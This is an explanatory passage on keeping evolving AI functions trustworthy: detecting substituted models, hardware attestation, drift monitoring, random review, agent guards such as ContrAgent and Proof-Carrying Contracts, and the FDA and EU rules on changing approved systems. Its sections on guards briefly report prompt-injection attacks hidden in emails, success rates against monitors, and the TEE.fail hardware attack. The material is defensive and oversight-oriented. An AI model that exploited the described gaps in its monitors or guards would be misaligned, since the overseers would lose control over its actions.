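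On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of catching the host in 13 of 16 settings. In one worrying exception, an older Qwen model stood in for a newer one and the requests resembled ordinary use. The method caught this substitution 69% of the time when one provider ran the older model, but never when the developer's own platform ran it. An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the host is honest.

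*API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights. *KBF* instead compares the suspect service with the developer's official one by testing the limits of what each model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. But 16 clean checks are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, so the method could still wrongly accuse many companies. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes.

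### What hardware attestation proves

An auditor who sends requests can only infer what is running. With *hardware attestation*, the server's chips provide signed evidence. The software runs in a protected environment that the host's operating system can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that anyone can trace to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends its data. The main processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report.

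According to *PAL\*M* (2026), the AI chip's report covers the chip's own configuration, such as its firmware. To prove which model is running, the measured software must therefore also check a hash of the model's weights when it loads them. A developer could publish this hash while keeping the weights secret, and the hospital could confirm each morning that the hash had not changed since the day of acceptance.

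Running a model in a protected environment slows it modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in one, it produced 15% less text per second with one request at a time and 3% less with 64 at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model. Adoption is a larger obstacle than speed, because the host has to offer attestation and publish enough about its software for customers to know which measurement to expect.

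| What the hospital wants to know | Does attestation prove it? |
|---|---|
| The server started with the expected software and weights | Yes, if the measurements cover both |
| That server answered this request | Only if the hospital's encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment |
| The integrator's instructions and documents are the same | Only if the measurements cover them too |
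| The software works correctly | No |
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | No |

Attestation would not have prevented the compiler fault that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025. The chips would have correctly reported that the servers were running Anthropic's chosen software, which contained a bug.

Physical tampering is a serious weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an inexpensive attack that defeated the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker must control the operating system and insert a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack takes about three minutes, after which nobody can trust the server's reports. An outsider would struggle to get this access, but a host already controls both the building and the operating system.

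A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, attached to the answer by the host, would avoid this problem. Chauvin and colleagues note that an early system needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) follows the same approach and aims to keep the overhead low for honest hosts. For now, attestation is more practical, and it protects well against a host that changes its software to save money. A hospital that fears its host might physically open the servers should choose a different host.

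## Monitoring and constraining the function in use

The triage function may start to miss more patients even if attestation proves every morning that it is running the model the hospital accepted. The letters can change, or doctors can revise their views on which letters are urgent. Both are forms of *input drift*, a change over time in the cases a function receives or in which answers are right for them.

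### Kinds of input drift

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for smaller companies that build medical AI, lists several problems that can appear once a model is in use. Three of them can break a guarantee without any change to the model:

- **Data drift:** the mix of inputs moves away from the data the model learned from, as when a new clinic sends letters in shorthand.
- **Concept drift:** the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new law alters who qualifies for a benefit.
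- **Data integrity faults:** inputs arrive damaged or in an unexpected form, as when a scanner drops the second page.

Concept drift is the hardest to notice, because the letters look the same as before. Suppose a new guideline makes unexplained weight loss a reason for urgent referral, so 200 letters a year that would have been routine are now urgent. The frozen function keeps marking them routine. As soon as the guideline takes effect, its misses rise from 25 in 5,000 urgent letters (0.5%) to 225 in 5,200 (4.3%).

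A model can also receive unfamiliar cases on its first day of use. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this "setting drift", because the hospital differs from the place where the developer trained the model. A good acceptance test can detect this drift but not drift that starts later.

### Drift measured in hospitals

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites, where its output did not affect any patient's care. The system scores each mammogram and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is above a threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for far more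 women than they intended, so they raised the thresholds.

| Recall rate | AI, first threshold | Human first reader, same period | AI, adjusted threshold | Human first reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had on the older data, so the main problem was the threshold. There had been an early sign of this in the older data, where the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on that machine's predecessor. Raising the threshold changed the system's decisions but not the model's weights, so a promise to keep the whole function unchanged would have ruled out the repair.

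The researchers found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density across 115,973 older mammograms. The live trial included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether this was still true in 2023.

Differences between groups can appear years after a model is trained. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models retrospectively on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. They also tested versions that software recalibrated whenever predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable.

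| Gap in accuracy | Frozen model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Women and men, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Black and White patients, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |

The choice of measure matters here too. The frozen pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, which preserved the gap. If the gap were the only measure, the frozen model would have scored better, although its predictions were worse for men and no better for women. The agency's ceiling on each group's error rate protects against this mistake.

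### The monitoring loop

The hospital should log each letter, its clinic, format and label, any later correction by a nurse, and the versions of the model, instructions, documents and tools. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a problem began with an update or with new kinds of letter.

Some signals can be monitored without knowing the right answers. A radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* suggested watching one of these, the distribution of a model's outputs. If the triage function normally marks 14.5% of letters urgent, chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure outside a range of about 11% to 18%. A figure outside that range is worth investigating. But if the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the share marked urgent would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, which this check would not detect.

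The hospital therefore needs several signals, each with a named person who must respond. These are invented:

| Signal | When the hospital knows | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in a format not tested at acceptance | Same day | Any such letter | Software sends it to a nurse at once |
| Share of letters marked urgent | Weekly | Below 11% or above 18% | The function's manager reruns the regression suite within a day |
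| Urgent letter marked routine | When a nurse or doctor reports it | One confirmed case | A senior doctor looks for similar letters the same day |
| Miss rate in the random sample | Monthly | An anytime-valid test shows that it is above the limit | The senior doctor switches to the fallback |

The last column is easy to neglect. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, takes its title from uncertainty about who should do this work. The senior doctor also needs the authority to switch the function off without first calling a meeting. Hospitals have had to stop using such functions before. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was out of use for a time after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic.

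### Delayed and missing outcomes

The hospital learns of a false alarm within days, when a specialist sees the patient, but it may never learn of a missed patient. Suppose the function misses 40 urgent letters in a year. Ten of the patients come back as emergencies, ten go to another hospital, and 20 wait for their routine appointments without anyone noticing the error. The hospital counts ten misses, a rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 0.8%. If another emergency department opens nearby and takes more of these patients, the hospital's measured rate could fall even if the function gets worse.

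In the mammography study, the AI's measured detection rate depended heavily on the length of follow-up. Over 39 months, 2,001 of the women turned out to have cancer, and the original screening had found only 876 of them. The AI detected 91.3% of the cancers found at screening, but 54.1% of all 2,001. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at first, so the AI's misses may not all have been avoidable. A monitor that waited for complete outcomes would report more than three years late.

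Researchers call outcomes *selective labels* when a decision determines which ones anyone sees. A lender knows whether accepted applicants repaid their loans, but not whether rejected ones would have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training on only the accepted cases can produce a poor model. In the benefits agency, caseworkers investigate the applications that the screener refers, but usually not those it lets through.

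Even among referred applications, some outcomes are missing. Suppose caseworkers would have cleared 120 referred applicants from group B, but 40 of them give up when the agency asks for more documents. If the agency counts abandoned claims as justified referrals, it will record 80 wrongful referrals instead of 120. The more of these applicants give up, the more accurate the screener will appear.

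Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves, which *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls *outcome performativity*. If the triage function marks a letter urgent and the patient gets treatment in time, the patient may never become seriously ill. Someone looking only at the outcome might count the letter as a false alarm, and retraining on such records would teach the model to mark similar letters as routine.

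### Random review and its cost

The remedy is the random review that both specifications already require, in which reviewers establish the right answer regardless of what the function decided. Doctors can judge a letter by its contents without waiting to see what happens to the patient. The letters need to be chosen at random because staff who pick suspicious-looking ones will miss errors that nobody suspects.

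*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends the same remedy for software companies that use automatic tests to decide which changes need a trial with users. Once a company stops running trials on changes that pass, the tests can become misleading while the remaining trials look normal. Running trials on a random fraction of the passing changes provides the missing evidence.

Finding errors by rereading letters takes a lot of doctors' time when errors are rare. The triage function marks about 43,000 letters routine each year. At the 1% limit, 50 of them are actually urgent, or one in 860. Doctors who reread 400 random letters marked routine each month would find about one missed patient every two months. At two minutes a letter, this takes one doctor 160 hours a year, or 320 hours in total if two doctors read each letter.

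The hospital can learn more from the same amount of review by combining random and targeted checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this design for checking labels that AI assigns to records. A person reads every record that looks doubtful and a random sample of the rest, and gives each sampled record extra weight to represent the unread ones. In one of its examples, a first sample of 400 records contained only four misses, too few to support a conclusion.

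Suppose a second model picks out 1,300 of the 43,000 routine letters as doubtful, and these contain 40 of the 50 missed patients. Doctors read all 1,300 and a random 3,500 of the others, so the total is still 4,800. The typical error in the estimated number of missed patients falls from about 20 to about 10. The random sample is still needed because, if a clinic adopts a shorthand that the second model can't interpret either, the new errors will be among the letters it didn't pick out.

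Random review at the agency also burdens applicants. Caseworkers should use the agency's existing records where they can, and payments should continue during the review.

### Detecting a gap between groups

Suppose the screener wrongly refers 4% of sound applications from group A, and drift raises the rate for group B from 4% to 6.5%. The 2.5-point gap now breaches the agency's 2-point limit. How quickly the agency can establish the breach depends on the size of group B. The table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detection, assuming a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an exactly known rate for group A.

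| Sound applications from group B each year | Time to show that a gap has opened | Time to show that it exceeds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | About 5 days | About 6 months |
| 3,000 | About 8 weeks | About 5 years |
| 300 | About 18 months | About 48 years |

Proving that a gap exists takes about 450 sound applications from group B, but proving that it exceeds 2 points takes about 14,300, because a gap of 2.5 points is so close to 2. The agency should therefore investigate as soon as it has good evidence that the gap is growing, without waiting for proof of a breach. The real times will be longer, because caseworkers need weeks to settle a referral and the agency will test repeatedly.

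No statistical test will detect harm to a group of 300 soon enough to protect it. Even Davis and colleagues, with records from a national health system, compared only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small. About 500 operations a quarter involved Asian or Pacific Islander patients, and at the average death rate of 1%, about five of them would have died each quarter. For very small groups, the agency can have a second caseworker read every referral before it delays a payment.

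Performance can differ between groups without the model having become unfair. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, with no major departures by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

The agency also needs to know who belongs to which group. The law may restrict what it can ask, and applicants may refuse to answer or fear that their answers will count against them. Davis and colleagues kept race out of the models but used patients' self-reported race to check the results. The agency can do the same by storing voluntary answers where the screener can't read them. But if the applicants who answer are mostly confident and well-documented, the figures will look better than they should.

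The alternative is to guess a person's group from a postcode or name, which tends to make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If 80% of the people the agency labels A and 80% of those it labels B really belong to those groups, true wrongful referral rates of 4% for A and 6.5% for B will be measured as 4.5% and 6%. The measured gap is then 1.5 points instead of 2.5, so a screener that breaches its guarantee passes the check.

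### Fixed limits and independent guards

Monitoring detects harm after it has begun. A *guard* is separate software that checks an output or action before it takes effect, whatever model produced it. The simplest guard is a fixed limit. If the agency normally refers about 55 applications a working day, its software can stop automatic referrals at 100 and alert a manager. A fault that made the screener refer half of all applications would then affect 100 people a day instead of 200.

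In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend relying on simple guards as far as possible, so that the safety of the whole system depends little on the AI. Engineers can understand a simple guard almost completely, which makes testing it far more informative. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and testers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of surviving another *n* hours. If they already have strong reasons to believe that it contains no faults, the same test supports confidence in roughly another 10*n* hours.

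Many guards have to interpret the same messy input as the model, so they can fail on it too. A program can send every letter containing "chest pain" to a nurse, but it will miss "tight across the chest", and it will miss both phrases if the scanner has garbled the page. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this risk by using different kinds of AI for the guard and the main system, with simpler guards behind them. The hospital would still have to measure how often the guard and the main system miss the same letter.

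### ContrAgent: rules about sequences of actions

For an agent, each action may be harmless while the order is dangerous. Sending a claimant's file is fine after an identity check and a serious breach before one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a guard that enforces rules about sequences:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending a file.
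2. ContrAgent runs simple true-or-false tests on the call and the session so far, such as which tools the agent has used and how often.
3. It uses the results to update its record of where the agent stands under each rule.
4. If the call would break a rule, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects it to a safe alternative or passes it to a person, and tells the agent why.

The rules can set an order ("no file before the identity check"), a maximum ("at most two requests for the same document") or a duty ("after granting an extension, record it"). An agent can fulfil a duty at any time before the session ends, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end and records a failure if the agent still does not fulfil them. A language model can help draft the rules, but ContrAgent checks them without one, so the same sequence always gets the same verdict.

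The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safety, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safety, weaker Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written procedure | 91% | 32% | 27% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 45% |
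| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Replacing the model halved the prompted agent's safety but left ContrAgent's unchanged, which is the stability a customer wants from an update. However, ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker model. The guard prevented forbidden actions but could not make the agent good at its task.

The 98% also depends on which rules a model tends to break. When the researchers replayed the rules over 5,435 recorded violations by 23 models, ContrAgent caught about 75%, with a range of 55% to 100% between models. It missed the rest mainly because nobody had written rules for them. An unchanged guard can therefore become less effective after a model update if the new model makes mistakes that the rules don't cover. The agency should replay its rules over the new model's trial sessions and have people read some of the sessions that pass.

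ContrAgent also monitors only tool calls. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents, it reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call, for example because the damage was in the agent's written reply.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

A rule such as "no payment above £500" is easy to check, but it may be stricter than necessary or fail to prevent the real harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties instead state what must remain true, and the agent must prove that each action preserves it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the action. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the trusted part of the system can stay small.

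Let *C* be the agreed condition. Before a tool call runs, the agent must prove that:

for every state *s* that satisfies *C* and fits what the agent can see, every state *s′* that the tool's model allows during the call also satisfies *C*.

The tool's model describes everything the tool might do. It must allow at least one outcome for the call, so that an agent can't exploit a case the model's author left out.

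Suppose the agency's agent makes emergency payments from a daily budget of £2,000, and the bank may charge up to £5 for each. If the agent has spent £1,500, it can prove that a payment of £490 is safe, because the total can't exceed £1,995. It can't prove this for £498, because the total might reach £2,003, even if the bank usually charges nothing. If the agent knows only that it has spent between £1,400 and £1,500, the proof must still hold for £1,500. Circumstances may change while the Airlock checks the proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of intervening steps.

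Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the protected property holds in the real world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. The proof covers every agent, including a malicious one, and any sequence of requests.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that can happen while the tool runs |
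| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies *C*, and automatic steps between calls preserve *C* |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, at most once and in time |
| Fidelity | The system's records continue to describe the world correctly |
| Adequacy | If the records satisfy *C*, what the parties wanted to protect is safe |
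| Isolation | The agent can affect the system and the world only through the Airlock |

The contract starts in a permitted state, and neither an automatic step nor an accepted call can take it out of the permitted states. The first four assumptions are therefore enough to prove by induction that the records always satisfy *C*. Fidelity and adequacy extend the result to the world, and isolation extends it to every agent. The researchers also checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean.

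None of the seven assumptions concerns the agent's model, so the agency could replace that model every week without weakening the theorem. It would have to re-examine the assumptions if the bank changed its fees. If the bank began to charge £8, the tool's model would no longer match the fees, and the agent could exceed the budget even with a valid proof.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will get anything done. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, so it could fail to send an emergency payment and still comply with its budget limit. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need, or what resources this takes.

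### What guards can hold constant

Some conditions depend on a judgment that can't be written as a formula. In the paper's main example, a travel agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and the contract names an "expert" to give the ratings, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The theorem guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the rating is accurate, since a flattering description could mislead the expert.

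The same boundary runs through the hospital's and the agency's guarantees:

| Promise | Can a guard keep it through a change of model? |
|---|---|
| The screener never suspends a payment | Yes, if it has no access to the payment system |
| The agent stays within its budget | Yes, if the records and tool models are correct |
| The agent checks identity before sending a file | It can enforce that the check comes first, but not that the check is right |
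| Every referral has a ground from the published list | Yes, but the ground may not be the real reason |
| The function misses at most 1% of urgent letters | No |
| Wrongful referral rates differ by less than 2 points | No, although a daily limit can reduce the number of people affected |

A guard can't enforce the promises that matter most to patients and claimants. For those, the hospital and agency still need acceptance tests, comparisons between versions, and random review.

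### Fallbacks and people out of practice

When monitoring raises an alarm or a guard blocks an action, the fallback takes over. The previous model is a good fallback after a bad update, but not after input drift, because it may read shorthand as badly as the current model does. In that case, a fixed rule that sends all shorthand letters to nurses would work better.

The hospital's final fallback is for nurses to read every letter. If the function normally passes them 5% of letters, they read about 48 a week, which takes about 2.4 hours at three minutes each. When the function is off, they have to read about 960 a week, which takes 48 hours. The hospital needs to know in advance who will do this and which work they will drop.

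Breast screening could face the same problem on a larger scale. UK services have two people read each mammogram. In a simulation by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI reduced the number of human readings by 46%. If a service let its staff shrink to match and then had to withdraw the AI, it would suddenly need almost twice as many human readings. The service would need some human second readers in any case, because the system can't process every mammogram.

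The nurses may also have lost practice. Suppose they missed 1% of urgent letters before the hospital introduced the function, but miss 3% after two years of reading very few. If the function's miss rate rises to 1.2%, it breaches the guarantee, and under the agreed rule nurses must then read every letter. That would more than double the number of urgent letters missed.

The hospital can prevent this by having nurses sort a random 10% of each week's letters without seeing the function's labels. They would read about 96 letters, of which about ten would be urgent. This keeps them in practice, and doctors can use the same letters to measure the nurses' miss rate and add to the random review. The hospital should also switch the function off for a day occasionally to check that letters still reach the nurses and that the nurses can keep up.

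Reviewers need time and authority as well as skill. According to the University of York, a white paper on AI in healthcare raises the concern that clinicians could become "liability sinks", bearing all legal responsibility for decisions influenced by a faulty system. A nurse who has ten seconds to approve each label is in that position. If the hospital counts human review as a safeguard, it should measure how often nurses correct wrong labels, for example by including letters whose correct labels doctors have already agreed on.

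## Regulators' rules for changing an approved system

Before a company can sell a medical device, it usually has to show a regulator, or an outside body acting for one, that the device is safe and works. The evidence comes from tests of one version. If the supplier of the triage function gets approval for version 1 and then retrains the model, nobody outside the company has reviewed evidence about version 2. Regulators therefore require a new application for significant changes.

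That rule suits a hip implant better than software that changes every few months. A supplier that learns its function misreads shorthand may leave the fault alone because a new application would take months, or it may persuade itself that the repair is minor and release it without seeking approval. If the London mammography system had been making real decisions under an approval that fixed its thresholds, it would have kept recalling too many women until somebody approved new thresholds.

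### Approving changes in advance

In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the supplier describes the changes it expects to make to a device and the tests each change must pass. The regulator reviews the plan together with the device. If the regulator approves them, the supplier can make those changes without applying again.

The main international account is IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), known as N90, which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised in August. It binds nobody, and some countries don't accept such plans at all. N90 divides a plan into three parts:

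- The *description of changes* lists each change, the reason for it and its boundaries. It also specifies whether every customer gets the same change or each hospital gets its own, and whether software or a person applies it.
- The *change plan* sets out the data, the tests and the acceptance criteria, which the supplier must fix in advance. It also covers how the supplier will release the change and tell users about it.
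- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

Every change must stay within the device's original intended use. A supplier could plan to retrain the triage function on newer letters, but would have to apply again if it wanted the function to recommend treatments.

If a change fails its tests, the supplier has to record the failure and must not release the change. The tests also have to cover requirements that the change was not meant to affect. This is sensible because fine-tuning can weaken behaviour that the training examples didn't cover. The supplier can't easily relax the criteria later, because a revised plan will probably need a new authorisation.

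N90 suggests comparing each changed version with the unmodified version, and describing the cumulative effect of the changes where possible. This guards against a series of small declines that are each within the tolerance margin. But N90 sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a supplier that keeps testing unacceptable versions may eventually have one pass by luck.

### Plans in the United States

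The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit power to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress granted that power in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 (Al-Faruque, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, 2026), which added Section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, stresses that the supplier avoids a new application only if it follows the authorised plan exactly. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, uses nearly the same three parts as N90.

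Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* gives an undated count of around 107 devices with authorised plans. One of the latest was PathAI's AISight Dx, which manages digital pathology images. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The two figures may come from different dates, but few AI devices seem to have an authorised plan.

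### A sample plan for the triage function

A short plan for the hospital's function might look like this. As before, the details are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the model on newer letters, at most twice a year; add one letter format at a time; edit the instructions to follow a revised referral guideline |
| Outside the plan | Recommending treatment, refusing a referral, removing the "nurse to read" outcome, or replacing the model with a different one |
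| Tests for every change | Miss rate at most 1%, and at most 0.3 percentage points above the original 0.5%; at most 10% of routine letters marked urgent; none of the 200 listed letters marked routine in any of five runs |
| Extra test for a new format | 299 urgent letters in that format, none marked routine |
| If a test fails | The current version stays in use; the supplier records the failure and uses fresh letters for its next attempt; after two failures it consults the regulator |
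| Release | One week's notice to nurses; the instructions for users name the new version and the formats it accepts |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could harm letters about rare conditions, so doctors read every test letter that the old and new versions label differently; the supplier compares each release with the version first approved |

The plan's usefulness for a new clinic depends on how quickly the clinic can supply the 299 urgent letters needed for the extra test. A clinic that sends a fifth of the hospital's letters would supply them in about 16 weeks, and nurses could read its letters until then. A clinic that sends 1% would take six years, so the supplier would have to collect similar letters from other hospitals or leave that format to the nurses permanently.

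A revised guideline is more urgent, because a frozen function starts missing more patients as soon as the guideline takes effect. The plan lets the supplier edit the instructions without a new application, but doctors first have to relabel the test letters under the new guideline, because the corrected function would fail a test that still used the old labels.

The plan does not let the supplier replace the model, although the supplier is most likely to need this change because pinned versions expire. The supplier could ask for permission to adopt "any successor that passes these tests". But N90 requires enough detail for a regulator to judge whether the device will stay safe, and nobody can describe a model that its developer has not yet built. A new model may also fail in ways that the tests for the old one don't cover. If the regulator refuses, each retirement of a model could require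 a new application, perhaps with only six months' notice.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA raised this problem on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to follow it with its main guidance, so formal rules for generative AI could also be years away.

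There is little precedent. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language model. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as generative AI, because Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

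The paper proposes testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The supplier would first run a broad set of benchmark tests on the finished device as hospitals will use it, not only on the underlying model. It would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example in a trial alongside existing practice. Innolitics counts ten kinds of benchmark test, including one for repeated runs and reworded inputs and one for emergencies. In the emergency test, a device fails if it sends every patient to hospital, just as it does if it misses an emergency.

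The results would become the baseline for later changes. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a supplier that altered the model, the prompts or the way the device looks up documents could *re-benchmark* the device by testing the same capabilities again. The benchmark would in effect be a regression suite supervised by the regulator. A PCCP could cover some of these changes, although the FDA recognises that suppliers may struggle to specify them fully in advance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for other changes, ranging from only documenting the change in the supplier's own quality system to getting the FDA's permission first.

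If the FDA requires permission for every prompt edit, suppliers will stop correcting prompts. If it only requires them to keep a record, an edit like the one that limited Claude Code's responses to 100 words could pass tests too narrow to reveal the harm and reach patients.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before approval if the supplier monitors it closely afterwards. The supplier could, for example, rerun benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review real outputs, and check for drift.

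Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one frozen version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it helps companies build such devices and get them cleared, but its point about frozen versions is correct.

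Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. The FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also notes that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, but the FDA's paper does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A hospital has the same problem if it has not decided how many missed urgent letters it can tolerate, and benchmarks and monitoring will not solve it.

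The triage example shows how the trade could harm patients. Suppose a function that misses 4% of urgent letters goes into use on little evidence. If doctors reread 400 letters marked routine each month, they need about three months for an 80% chance of showing that the function exceeds the 1% limit. By then it would have missed about 50 urgent patients, compared with about 12 for a function exactly at the limit. An acceptance test with 299 urgent letters would almost certainly have stopped it, since a function this poor passes about once in 200,000 attempts.

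Monitoring is much more useful for faults that no practical test can find in advance, such as drift or a failure on one letter in 10,000. The FDA could reasonably accept uncertainty about those faults, but it would have much less reason to accept uncertainty about a common error that testing a few hundred letters would reveal.

The trade also depends on somebody doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's focus on it, but that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The developer knows the model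 best, but only the hospital has the letters and the doctors who can relabel them, so a rule that made developers responsible would still have to give them access to this evidence.

Industry also wants clearer rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects that the FDA's proposed risk scale gives suppliers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on it. It fears that a small difference in how a supplier describes a device could lead to very different requirements, and that suppliers would therefore design their products around the boundaries. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". The Chamber is probably right about this, because a high general score is a poor guide to how often a function misses an urgent letter. The FDA received more than 500 comments in all, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

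### Updates by an outside model developer

Many devices will run on a general model from another company. The FDA paper asks how a device supplier should detect and assess updates by the model's developer. In 2024 Innolitics had asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. A nightly test would catch a large change quickly but miss a small one, since a test on even 300 urgent letters can't distinguish a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 0.8%. The hospital would also have to keep sending the host the same letters.

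The device supplier may also know little about the model's training, weaknesses or planned updates. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary *master file*. The developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, device suppliers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's structure, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results for different groups of patients. It could also include the developer's commitments to give notice of updates.

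A master file would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use, and the device supplier would still have to show that its own product is safe. An FDA reviewer could learn from the file that a developer promises 30 days' notice. But the hospital would benefit only if the notice reached the supplier and left enough time for testing, so private contracts would still be necessary.

The scheme's main weakness is that it is voluntary. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices may be a small part of a large developer's business, and a written commitment would restrict how the developer updates a model that millions of other people use. Device suppliers could strengthen that incentive by choosing models with a master file, provided at least one good model has one. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive,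 expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report their own updates.

### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea. A supplier (a "provider" in the Act) must complete a *conformity assessment* before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and a new one if it later makes a *substantial modification*. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's main requirements or changes its intended purpose.

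Suppliers can therefore plan changes in advance, as they can with a PCCP. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 states explicitly that changes do not count as substantial if the supplier determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The two schemes differ in who reviews the plan. An FDA reviewer reads a PCCP before authorising it. For most systems listed in Annex III, including those that evaluate eligibility for benefits, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. The supplier of the benefits screener could write a permissive plan, approve it and follow it before any outsider sees it. Medical devices get more scrutiny because they are assessed under the existing device rules, which often require an outside body.

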